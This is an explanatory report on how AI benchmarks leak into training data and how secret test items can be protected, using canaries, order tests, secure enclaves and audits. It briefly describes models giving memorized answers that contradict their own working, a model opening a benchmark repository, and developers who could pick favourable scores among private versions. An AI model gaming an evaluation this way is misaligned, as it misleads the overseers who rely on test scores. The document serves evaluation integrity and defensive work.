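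The rule for counting matches also matters. A filter that drops any document with one shared eight-word sequence would catch the "five hours" version, but one that requires 40% of the eight-word sequences to match would miss it. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for searching very large text collections, measures overlap with passages of 50 characters, each starting at a new word. It rates an item as clean if fewer than 20% of its passages appear in the collection and as dirty if at least 80% do. The sourdough sentence would count as clean if the web contained only the "five hours" version, because every 50-character passage in it includes the changed word. Changing one word has less effect on the rating of a longer question.

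Developers use quite different rules to detect test items in training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open models, describes a filter that starts from any shared sequence of eight tokens and extends the match from there. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), which covers a much smaller model, describes a filter that requires a shared sequence of 13 tokens and a similarity of at least 0.60 between the texts as a whole. This filter removed 23 training examples that overlapped with three benchmarks, but the paper warns that filtering doesn't prove zero contamination.

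The K2-Horizon developers searched the training data for questions from 208 benchmarks, but removed the matching documents only for the 18 benchmarks whose results they report. The other 190 may include questions that these models trained on. Matches were rare, at most 0.026% of the documents in any type of data. However, that highest rate was in the reasoning exercises for the last stage of training, which a model has the least time to forget.

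A developer's other filters can make leakage worse. Companies often use a classifier to select the best-written pages, and some classifiers rank benchmark questions near the top, perhaps because they resemble textbook material. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English models, calculates that if a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages and a leaked question is among them, the question becomes about 20 times as likely to appear in a given batch of training data. The Gaperon team's own classifier hardly favoured benchmark questions, so developers can avoid the problem if they look for it.

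### What model reports say about filtering

The most detailed account from a leading company is the one Anthropic gave for Claude Opus 4.5. The company used three filters:

- It removed documents with at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. A forum post with four of the 60 virology questions and their answers would pass.
- For longer items, it removed documents in which more than 40% of the 20-token sequences overlapped with a benchmark. A short question may not even contain 20 tokens.
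- It removed documents with the BIG-bench canary or one from the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, and sometimes removed associated documents too.

Staff then searched the remaining data by hand for fragments of the benchmarks. They still found rephrased questions, official solutions and model-written answers from AIME, a school mathematics competition. They had become suspicious after reading a transcript in which the model's working led to the fraction 27,903/32,768. The problem asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which would have made the answer 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer, which did not follow from its working. Anthropic asked benchmark publishers and users to attach canaries to both the questions and models' answers.

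Reports from 2026 are mostly shorter on this subject. In February, Anthropic referred readers of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card to the earlier description and warned that leaked questions may have inflated the model's score of 99.79% on AIME 2025. According to *Section 6*, part of a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic later left out MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, because it couldn't resolve its concerns about contamination. The same summary's page on benchmark contamination mentions an image filter that uses perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints that stay similar when somebody resizes or slightly alters a picture. Image filters matter for virology because many of its test questions come with a photograph, which a text filter can't recognise.

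Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 has no section on decontamination. In the card, Anthropic acknowledges that it had not checked whether the training data included the June 2026 paper abstracts behind one mathematics benchmark.

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists filters for quality, duplicates, safety, personal information and illegal content, but none for benchmarks or canaries. The EU's template doesn't ask about those, so OpenAI may well have such filters without listing them. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* for data processing, and that card describes the removal of irrelevant or harmful content. Google, which defended its benchmark filter in a comment thread, could easily have described the filter in that card. Kili Technology, a data company, notes that the technical report for Google's open Gemma 4 models mentions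 decontamination without explaining the method.

Someone who has written a virology suite can't tell from these documents whether any company filters it out of its training data. They should write to each developer, name the suite and its version, and ask which filtering rule the developer applied, how many documents it removed, and on what date. They would learn very little from a developer that confirms it filters but doesn't give the rule.

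### Test for the whole file by the order of its questions

An author who has no canary result, or an ambiguous one, can test for leakage with a method that Oren and colleagues proposed in 2023. The author checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the benchmark file in its published order than in other orders, which can happen if the model trained on the file and learned the order of its questions.

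For the virology suite, the tester joins the 60 questions into one text in the published order and records the probability the model assigns to it. The tester then repeats this for 999 random shuffles of the questions. If 12 of the shuffled versions are at least as probable as the published one, p = 13/1,000, or 0.013. A model that wasn't trained on the file should not tend to assign a higher probability to the published order, so this result would be fairly good evidence that the model was trained on it. Unlike a canary, the order can't get into the training data through a blog post that only mentions the benchmark.

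The test assumes that the published order is arbitrary. If the questions run from easy to hard, or by topic, a model might assign that order a higher probability even if it was never trained on the file. The author can make the order arbitrary by shuffling the questions with a random number generator before publication and keeping a record of the shuffle. The tester also has to remove question numbers, because they would reveal the order.

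The test also needs the model's probabilities, so often only the developer can run it. It detects only copies that keep several questions in their published order. If people quoted the 60 questions on 60 different forums, or someone shuffled the file before posting it, the model could have memorized every answer and still pass. *Benchmark Contamination* concludes more generally that probing a closed model from outside can't establish that the items weren't in its training data.

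### Release day

The author of the virology suite could work through this list before putting the 60 questions online:

1. Search the web for distinctive phrases from every question. If a close match already exists, replace the question.
2. Test several current models on all 200 questions and save the results. OpenAI dates its newest training data for GPT-6 Astra to 6 August 2026, so that model can't have trained on questions that first appear in December, and it can serve as a clean comparison later.
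3. Shuffle the questions and record how.
4. Draw 1,000 random strings, choose one for the files, and store the rest offline. Add the BIG-bench string as well, and put both beside every question.
5. Move the answers to a separate file, and limit submissions if a server does the scoring.
6. Encrypt the question file, and check that the password isn't in the code repository.
7. Put the download behind a sign-in, with a licence that forbids training, reposting and modified copies.
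8. Download the files from a new account and open them, to make sure that the canaries are there and the answers aren't.
9. Write to the developers with the date, the version, the canaries and the request to filter.
10. Choose someone to search for copies every month.

After that, these signs suggest that a protection has failed:

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
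| A model completes the suite's own canary with web search off | Someone printed the string on a page without any questions | Search for such pages, then test the model on reworded questions |
| A model recites the second half of a question | The question uses a stock phrase | Try other questions, and try a model from before publication |
| The right answer follows working that leads to a different one | A lucky guess, if there are few options | Change the numbers or the conditions and ask again |
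| A model does much better on the 60 published questions than on the 140 secret ones | The harmless questions are easier, or it is chance: near a score of 50%, the margin of error for the gap is about 15 points | Compare the gap with that of the models tested before release |
| A copy appears on another website | None | Ask the site to remove it, record the date, and treat those questions as leaked for any model with newer training data |
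| A transcript shows the model opening the benchmark's repository | The model was looking for a tool | Block the site, mark any answer it found there as wrong, and rerun the question |

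## Testing closed models on secret items

Of the virology suite's 200 questions, 140 are kept secret, but they are useful only once a model answers them. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run the test on their own computer. A closed model's weights stay on the company's machines, so a tester has to send the questions there. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because those machines must decrypt a question before the model can answer it. They also produce the reply, so the company has the correct answer whenever the model gets it right.

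### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who can read the questions | Who holds the model | Whom the participants must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access with a no-logging contract | The tester and the company | The company | The company, to save nothing and to run the model it named |
| Government tester | The government, and the company if the test runs on its machines | Usually the company | The government, and often the company too |
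| Weights handed to the tester | The tester | The company and the tester | The tester, to keep the weights safe |
| Neutral host | The questions' authors and the host | The company and the host | The host, with both |
| Secure enclave | The tester | The company | The chip's manufacturer, the software in the enclave and whoever verifies it |

Ordinary access is the easiest to arrange. The tester sends questions over the internet as any customer would, and the company promises to process them without saving them. Writing for Google DeepMind, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that such safeguards have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), including Isaac and Lum, warn in *Double Blind Evals* that even these safeguards could fail to prevent accidental leaks into later training. Both statements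 may be true, since an outsider would have little chance of noticing a leak.

Virology questions may be especially likely to be logged because they resemble the requests that companies look for when they monitor for misuse, so the contract should cover that monitoring too. The tester also has to trust the company about which model answered. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) describes the question set behind its score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 as "semi-private", a fair term for questions that are unpublished but that companies' machines have processed.

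A government tester can work with classified information, and a company that misused a government's questions would have a lot to lose. But if the government tests a model through ordinary access, the company can read its questions as easily as anyone else's. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies' own machines process the tasks in the White House's classified cyber benchmarks.

Giving a tester the model's weights moves the risk to the company. The weights are worth a lot of money, and someone who stole them from a small non-profit could remove the model's safeguards and use it for an attack, so companies have good reasons to refuse. Trask and colleagues know of no outside tester who has received a readable copy of a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark. Some testers get access to weights for other purposes, such as studying a model's internal workings, but they tend to have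 close ties to the company.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST launched a neutral host, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. A part of NIST other than CAISSI runs it. AITE has two groups of participants (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can get, with a task for models to do on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST runs on the datasets and scores in the same way. Data providers learn how well top models do on their task without running the test themselves, and model providers learn how their models compare with others.

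NIST tests models in the order they arrive and publishes each model's name, scores and margins of error on a leaderboard. According to NIST's *FAQs*, it protects the submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that the government hasn't classified. Later, when it hopes to offer hundreds of tests, NIST aims to accept datasets that already belong to that category.

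NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests so far. The results below come from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, which in mid-August showed only one model, an unnamed example.

| Subject | What the model does | Trials | Example model's result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Judges from an image whether a device contains no dot, one or two | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
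| Human genome | Checks whether a set of genetic variants was identified correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety | Decides whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

On the genome test, the example model did worse than a coin toss, which would have an average error rate of 0.5.

None of the three tests covers a dangerous capability, although Kelley describes the programme as focused on safety analysis. The public safety test involves spotting emergencies. The genome test involves biology, but a model that passed it would be useful for checking sequencing data, not for making a pathogen more dangerous.

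The virology team could apply to be a data provider, since NIST plans to add language tasks. The team might wait a long time, because in the early phases NIST chooses data providers partly by how easily it can integrate their tests. Participation is also voluntary, so a company that expects an awkward score can opt out. And a first-come, first-served queue doesn't guarantee a result before a model's release, when a dangerous-capability score matters most. NIST could solve this by giving unreleased models priority, but it would still hold both the questions and the models, so a single break-in could expose them all.

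### Inside a double-blind evaluation

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Trask and colleagues use one for what they call a double-blind evaluation, in which the tester never sees the model's weights and the company never sees the test questions.

The first protection is memory encryption. Each time the enclave starts, the chip generates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key stays in dedicated hardware that no software can read, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. An engineer at the cloud company who copied the memory would get only unreadable data.

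Encryption alone wouldn't protect the questions, because the software inside the enclave could send them to the company. The tester therefore needs proof of which software is running, which the chip provides as an attestation. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters that layer. The chip signs the list of hashes with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

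The tester compares these hashes with the expected ones, which they can get by building the same software from its public source code or by relying on someone who has. This works only if every build produces an identical file. If so, a single honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. The tester also sends a random number for the chip to include in the attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new.

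An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. An enclave that allowed remote logins, for example, could have a valid attestation while an administrator changed its code. Each side therefore has to review the other's code before it runs, but this may reveal things they want to keep secret, such as how the company's model works or how the tester grades it.

Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list. These functions are basic operations from open-source libraries, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and none can send data out of the enclave. The tester can therefore be confident that the hidden code can't send the questions out, even without knowing what it calculates.

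For the virology suite, the whole procedure would go like this:

1. The company and the authors agree on the test, and one of them rents an enclave from a cloud provider. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
2. Both ask the enclave for an attestation and check it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions, such as a toy model and five questions about bread.
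4. The company uploads its weights and code, and the authors upload the 140 questions and the grading code.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from the hidden parts, and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they agreed should have it.
7. The enclave shuts down.

The basic design returns only an aggregate score, such as 70 of 140 correct. This keeps hazardous answers inside the enclave, but the authors can't read transcripts to see whether the model refused or the automatic grader made mistakes. They could instead ask for the full answers and withhold them from the company.

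### The trials with Gemini

Google DeepMind announced two trials of this method on 27 August 2026. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation, ran one of them on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. OpenMined, another non-profit, develops the software that managed the uploads and approvals in both trials and describes it in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

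AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* gives its size as 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language. The prompts in the trial came from a reserve that no model had processed, and they covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses and had its staff judge them, so it received the responses and not just a total.

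Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other trial, using its own private prompts to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

Trask and colleagues report no scores and don't say how many prompts the testers used, so the paper is evidence about the method, not about Gemini. Both trials tested whether the model would produce harmful content. Secrecy is at least as useful for this kind of test as for a capability test, because a leak can make the model look safer than it is. A capability test would be harder to set up, since the tester might need a version of the model without safety training, and a hacking suite would need tools and target computers inside the enclave.

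### What the testers still had to trust

Google owned the model in these trials, and it also ran the cloud. In principle that shouldn't matter, because an enclave is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. However, Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps, and all of them increased the testers' reliance on Google:

- Gemini's code included proprietary parts, and rewriting it with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. The reviewers therefore couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the agreed list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
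- Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because the build process uses private signing keys. Its source code is open, and outsiders have validated the build process.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

Half of the paper's 30 authors work at Google, so it is to their credit that they list these gaps.

The trials therefore protected the prompts much better against accidents than against deliberate cheating, and accidents are probably the more common problem. Under a no-logging contract, one wrong setting could save the prompts to a log and later to a training set. In the enclave, the prompts never pass through the company's ordinary logs. Google could still have cheated by hiding a copying routine in the code that nobody inspected, but that would have taken planning and the cooperation of several engineers, for a small gain.

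Testers could rely less on the company by using a different cloud provider and having someone else verify the attestation. An earlier pilot by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024 did both. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the partners used Microsoft's cloud, with verification by Microsoft and Nvidia. The pilot involved no real secrets, since the model was the old, public GPT-2 and the test was five rows of a public biology dataset.

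In that pilot, with everyone on the same call, the partners took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on the test and run it. Transferring files and computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The 2026 paper likewise names legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. A standard contract and set of approved code that every tester and company could reuse would probably save more time than faster chips.

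Verifying an enclave properly takes much longer than half an hour. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, spent 100 person-days reviewing a different private-computing system at Google, including 15 on the public report. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a similar audit that found 28 problems in WhatsApp's enclave service, eight of them severe. In one case, the system loaded configuration files after it had computed the hashes. A malicious insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those files to run other code without changing the attestation. A virology suite's developers can't commission a 100-person-day audit for each test, but they could require a platform with a published independent audit.

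The speed and cost of running a model in an enclave depend on the hardware. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a similar system at the University of Cambridge with an enclave that couldn't use graphics chips. Running a small Llama model in it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and was about 110 times slower than on an ordinary graphics chip, where it cost $0.12. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and it answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version outside the enclave. A loss like that could make a dangerous-capability test miss a real danger. Graphics chips with enclaves largely avoid these problems, and Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%. But their trial fitted on one chip, and they leave the largest models, which need many chips working together, for future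 work.

Schnabl and colleagues' system also publishes a hash of the model's weights alongside its score. A customer could later check that the model answering their requests is the one that was tested, which neither a no-logging contract nor a system card can prove. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which one to trust. For hazardous questions, the risk outweighs this benefit, because one broken enclave is enough to leak them.

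Even a perfect enclave blocks only one of the five routes by which answers reach a model. A company that never sees the questions also can't point out errors in the answer key, so other people have to check for them.

### How use spends a secret set

Most benchmark authors will have to rely on ordinary access for now, and every test will use up some of their secret questions. Once a company's machines have processed a question, the company's next model may have been trained on it, even if the contract forbids that. Authors can plan for this by not reusing questions that a company's machines have processed outside an enclave to judge that company's later models.

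The number of tests a set allows then depends on how precise each test has to be. For a score near 50%, a test needs about 0.96/m² questions, where m is the margin of error. A margin of 10 points therefore takes 0.96/0.1², or 96 questions. The table shows how many tests one company could take before it had seen every question. The larger sets are the sizes of DualChem and of AILuminate's private set in one language.

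| Margin of error | Questions per test | Tests from 140 questions | Tests from 600 | Tests from 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 43 | 3 | 13 | 279 |
| 10 points | 96 | 1 | 6 | 125 |
| 7 points | 196 | 0 | 3 | 61 |
| 5 points | 384 | 0 | 1 | 31 |

Dividing the 140 virology questions at random into three batches of 46, with two left over, would give each test a margin of error of about 14 points. A company that tests a new model every four months would use up all three batches in a year, so the benchmark's developers should start writing new questions well before then.

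The same batch of questions can be used to test different companies' models, because OpenAI can't see the questions in Anthropic's logs. This saves questions and makes the companies' scores comparable. But if any company leaks a batch onto the open web, it can no longer be used to test anyone's models. If the chance of a leak is 2% per company, which is only a guess, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five companies and 45% with 30. A batch of hazardous questions should therefore go only to companies whose models might plausibly have the capability.

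Scores on different batches are hard to compare because one batch may be easier. When two models take different batches of 46 questions, the margin of error for the gap between their scores is about 20 points. The company should therefore run its previous model on the new batch in the same session. This uses no extra questions, and because both models answer the same ones, an unusually hard batch lowers both scores.

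All the runs of a batch should take place in one session, because repeat runs show the company no new questions. How much the extra runs help depends on the model. If it always gets the same questions right, five runs are no more informative than one, and the margin of error stays at 14 points. If it has a 50% chance on every question, five runs reduce the margin to about 6 points. Repeated runs can therefore reduce the number of questions needed, but they can't replace a larger set.

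The authors can begin with the 60 published questions and use a secret batch only if the result could affect the decision. Suppose the danger threshold is 45%. A model that gets 37 of 46 secret questions right has scored 80%, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so another batch is unnecessary. A model that gets 24 right has scored 52%, which is too close to the threshold, and a second batch would reduce the margin to about 10 points. The authors have to write this rule down before the test so that no one can keep adding batches until the score falls on the side of the threshold they want.

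In an enclave, the company doesn't see the questions, so the benchmark's developers can reuse them for many models. But the company may still see the scores and exploit them. Trask and colleagues cite research in which one leading lab tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best result. On a dangerous-capability test, a company might prefer to publish the worst. Suppose 27 versions can each answer half of the 140 questions, and chance affects each score independently. The standard error is 4.2 percentage points, so the lowest of the 27 scores will typically be about 42%, or two standard errors below the true value. That version would fall below the 45% threshold even though it is as capable as the others.

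The authors can prevent this by allowing one scored test per planned release and publishing every score, including those of versions the company decided not to release. They should also keep a ledger recording each test's date, company, model version, arrangement and question numbers. If a batch leaks, the ledger will show which companies had it and which later scores to doubt.

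## Reviewing secret items and issuing new versions

If the answer key is wrong for one of the 140 secret virology questions, nobody outside the team that wrote them can point this out. The team has to arrange outside review even though most outsiders will never read the questions. It also has to correct and replace questions without making the old scores useless.

### How often benchmark items are wrong

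Wrong answers are common even in the answer keys of famous benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions meant to be too hard for the leading models. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the official answers to the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions against the scientific literature. Ríos reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) that the literature contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse used an AI agent as well as human experts, and the agent may have misread some papers. But Scale AI, one of the exam's developers, found an error rate of 18% in its own check.

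The exam's developers kept a question only if leading models got it wrong, which lets through questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and models answer 80% of the sound ones correctly. The rule removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190, but it removes almost none of the 50 bad ones, because a model that gives the right answer doesn't match the key. The share of bad questions rises from 5% to 21%. Careful review could have caught such errors, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. The developers of a dangerous-capability suite run the same risk if they drop every question that current models can answer.

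Other audits have found fault rates from under 1% to over 50%. OpenAI audited the coding benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and SWE-Bench Pro, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. *SALUS* (2026) covers BIRD, which tests whether a model can turn a question into a database query. *MisleadQA* (2026) reports its developers' audit of their own test items, which use misleading texts.

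| Benchmark | Items reviewed | How the reviewers chose them | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 321 | All text-only chemistry and biology questions | About 30% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | Tasks that OpenAI's o3 often failed | 59.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 | Tasks that an automatic filter flagged | 27.4% to 34.1% of all 731 |
| BIRD | 200 of 1,534 | At random | 34% |
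| MisleadQA | 150 | By a fixed rule within each group of items | 0.7% |

BIRD's 34% is the best estimate here for a whole benchmark, because the sample was random and the reviewers didn't work for its maintainers. The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified is too high to apply to all 500 tasks, since a model is more likely to fail a faulty task. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the benchmark. MisleadQA's low rate comes from a review by six members of the developers' research group, who assumed the source texts were factually correct and checked only whether the items followed the intended design.

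BIRD's maintainers also reviewed their benchmark themselves and published corrections in November 2025, but these changed only 21 of the 68 items that *SALUS* counts as wrong. A benchmark therefore needs outside review even if its own team has reviewed it.

A wrong answer key usually makes a model look less capable than it is, but faults in test items can also raise a score. OpenAI's human reviewers considered only 65.9% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks sound, yet the best model passed 80.3% of all the tasks, so it must have passed more than 100 broken ones. Some of those had tests too weak to detect an incomplete solution.

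*HLE-Verified* (2026), an item-by-item revision of Humanity's Last Exam, found more faults in the answers and explanations than in the questions. Reviewers of a secret suite therefore need to see the answer keys and the reasoning behind them.

### What outsiders can check

MLCommons (2026) argues that a benchmark's method should be open even when its prompts have to stay private. For the virology suite, the team could start by publishing its item-writing guide. The guide would state what evidence an answer key needs, how many experts must answer a question without seeing the key, and when the team would reject a question. An outsider could then object, for instance, that one supporting paper isn't enough if other laboratories have failed to repeat its result.

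The 60 published questions show how the team applies its guide. But the team published them because they were harmless, so their fault rate may differ from the secret questions' rate. Hazardous questions may well have more faults, because scientists publish less about hazardous subjects, leaving writers fewer sources to check. The team could also publish a few hazardous questions with the dangerous details blacked out.

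Only reviewers who have agreed to secrecy can judge the rest of the questions. They should be virologists who don't work for an AI company and didn't help write the suite, and they should answer each question before seeing the answer key. Their confidentiality agreement should cover the text of the questions but not their verdicts, so that a reviewer is free to say publicly, for example, "I read 60 questions, considered five faulty, and the team corrected three." The team can log these objections as it logs objections to a draft, with a code in place of the question.

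Test results can help reviewers find suspicious items. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models on statistics exams, flagged every multiple-choice question on which at most one model's answer matched the key. Manual review then found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. This check takes little effort and works on secret questions, but it misses a wrong key when the models make the same mistake as the person who wrote it. It would also flag many hard virology questions that are sound.

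When the team retires a harmless question, it can publish the question, its answer key and the models' past results. Outsiders can then check some of the old scores, even if a year late. If five of 20 retired questions have wrong answer keys, readers have good reason to doubt the current questions by the same writers. The team can leave hazardous retired questions with a government institute so that a later reviewer can still examine them.

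### Auditing a random sample

An independent audit gives readers an estimate of how many secret questions are faulty. Neither the team nor the auditor should pick the sample by hand. *MisleadQA* describes a repeatable rule in which its developers combined each item with a published number, hashed the result, and selected items by the order of the hashes. A team that chose the number itself could try hundreds of numbers until the sample contained only good questions, so the auditor should choose it after the team has fixed the list of items.

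Suppose the auditor draws 60 questions and the reviewers find 3 faulty. The best estimate of the fault rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 14%. The lower limit, 1.0%, is the fault rate at which a sample of 60 would contain three or more faulty questions only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit, 13.9%, is the rate at which it would contain three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

That interval applies to a very large suite. Here the auditor has seen 60 of 140 questions, which narrows the interval to between 3 and 16 faulty questions, or 2% to 11%. Once the team has corrected the three faulty questions the auditor found, up to 13 may remain among the other 80.

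The difference could affect a decision. Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions, the danger threshold is 45%, and the grader marks every right answer to a faulty question as wrong. With 5% faulty questions, the model scores 47.5% and crosses the threshold, but with 11%, it scores 44.5% and stays below it.

Reviewing all 140 questions would be better if enough virologists can get access. Sampling is more useful for a large set, such as AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts. If about 5% of those were faulty, reviewing a random sample of about 460 would be enough to estimate the rate to within two percentage points.

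A review that finds no faults may still have missed some. *VeRA* (2026) describes an expert audit that found no errors in automatically generated mathematics problems. For the 209 new variants audited, the 95% upper limit on the error rate was 1.4%. But variants of the same original problem share the program that computes their answers, so one bug could spoil all of them. Counting each of the 149 groups of variants once raised the limit to 2.0%. Virology questions that one person wrote from the same paper could also share a mistake.

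### Proving that the items haven't changed

A hash commitment lets the team prove that it didn't change a question or an answer key after seeing the scores. The team puts the 140 questions, keys and grading rules in one file and computes the file's fingerprint with SHA-256, a standard hash function. Nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint. The team publishes the fingerprint before the first test. An auditor who receives the file later can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches the published one.

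With one fingerprint for the whole file, an auditor must have all 140 questions to check any of them. If the team publishes a separate fingerprint for each question, it can later release a retired question and prove that it was in the suite without revealing the others. Short texts need extra protection. If the team hashed only the answer to question 12, a letter from A to E, anyone could hash all five letters and see which one matches. The team can prevent this by adding a long random string to each item before hashing and revealing the string when it releases the item.

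A commitment can't show that the questions are correct, because a team can commit to a wrong answer key. It also can't show that nobody has leaked the questions.

### Secret questions from public programs

Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, combines a hash commitment with a quick way to replace leaked questions. The benchmark covers calculations that hospital physicists do, such as how long to run a radiation beam. These aren't dangerous capabilities, but some dangerous-capability suites could use the method. It works like this:

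1. Ten public programs, called generators, each draw the numbers for a case, write the question and compute the answer.
2. Nusrat keeps a secret key of 32 bytes. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, so nobody can guess it.
3. A keyed hash function turns the key into a secret seed for each case. The seed determines which numbers the generator draws. This gives a test set of 1,200 questions.
4. Nusrat publishes a SHA-256 fingerprint that fixes the numbers in the test questions, and fingerprints of the software that fix the wording and the grading.
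5. If the questions leak, a new key produces a new test set from the same generators.

Outsiders can run the generators with public seeds and look for mistakes, so they can check how the secret questions are made without seeing them. But a company can train a model on the generators' output. Nusrat warns that this would make the secret test less informative, and that a new key would only partly help.

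The method requires questions whose answers a program can compute. It would suit a question about how far to dilute a sample better than one about why a cell culture died. On a hazardous subject, a public generator would give hazardous answers to anyone who ran it, so only vetted reviewers could inspect it.

A mistake in a generator can affect every question it produces. Nusrat and an AI coding assistant therefore wrote a second program from the same specification, and the two programs agreed almost exactly on 60,000 questions. The second program also exposed five ambiguous questions, which Nusrat rewrote. After testing the models, Nusrat read the radiation-shielding report behind one of the generators and found that one of the rewritten questions contradicted it. The programs had agreed because both followed the same specification, which contained the mistake. A corrected question therefore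 needs a new review, preferably by someone who checks it against the original source. No outside medical physicist had yet reviewed these questions, although Nusrat plans a blind review.

### Issuing a new version

Replacing questions changes what a score means, so the virology team should publish its procedure for revisions before it needs one. The procedure could have these steps:

1. The team opens a revision when reviewers confirm a fault, when a question leaks, when most models score near the maximum, or when experts change their view of the threat. It also reviews the suite once a year in case nobody has reported a problem.
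2. A panel without AI company employees decides whether to correct, replace or retire each affected question. It writes down its reasons before it learns how the change would affect any company's score.
3. The team gives the suite a new number. Version 1.0.1 fixes spelling, version 1.1 changes some questions but keeps enough of them to compare scores, and version 2.0 changes the threat, the format or the grading so much that old and new scores aren't comparable.
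4. The team publishes a change log that identifies secret questions only by their codes.
5. The team rescores earlier models where it can, and publishes the old and new scores together.
6. The team announces the date after which nobody should use the old version for decisions. The old scores stay in the public record.

Here is an invented change log for version 1.1:

| Item | Change | Reason | Earlier scores |
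|---|---|---|---|
| S-012 | New answer key | Two reviewers disagreed with the key, and the team had misread its source | Regraded from saved answers |
| S-083 | Temperature added to the question | Two answers were defensible | Models answered again |
| S-101 | Retired | A copy appeared on a forum | Dropped for every model |
| S-141 | Added | Replaces S-101 on the same topic | None |

If only the answer key was wrong, the team can regrade the saved answers. Nusrat did this after finding two problems in the shielding questions. Twelve answers from six models had been marked wrong even though they followed the report. Accepting them would raise Gemini 4 Argon's score from 99.5% to 100% and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 99.7% to 99.8%. The statistical tests would still separate the same 51 of the 66 pairs of models. Nusrat published these effects, left the version 1.0 scores unchanged and announced the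 corrections for version 1.1.

If the question itself has changed, the models have to answer it again. That may be impossible for a model its developer has withdrawn, in which case its score applies only to the old version of the benchmark.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was a corrected version of an older benchmark. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with 500 tasks, selected from 1,699 that software engineers had reviewed, with three engineers on each task. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

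One reason was that some tests reject correct solutions. The other was leakage, since the tasks come from public code that many companies train on. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

The two problems were worse together than either was alone. In one task, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't mention. GPT-5.2 had memorized from the program's release notes that a later version had this setting, and it solved the task. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On a task like this, a model that has memorized the answer scores higher than an equally skilled one that has never seen it.

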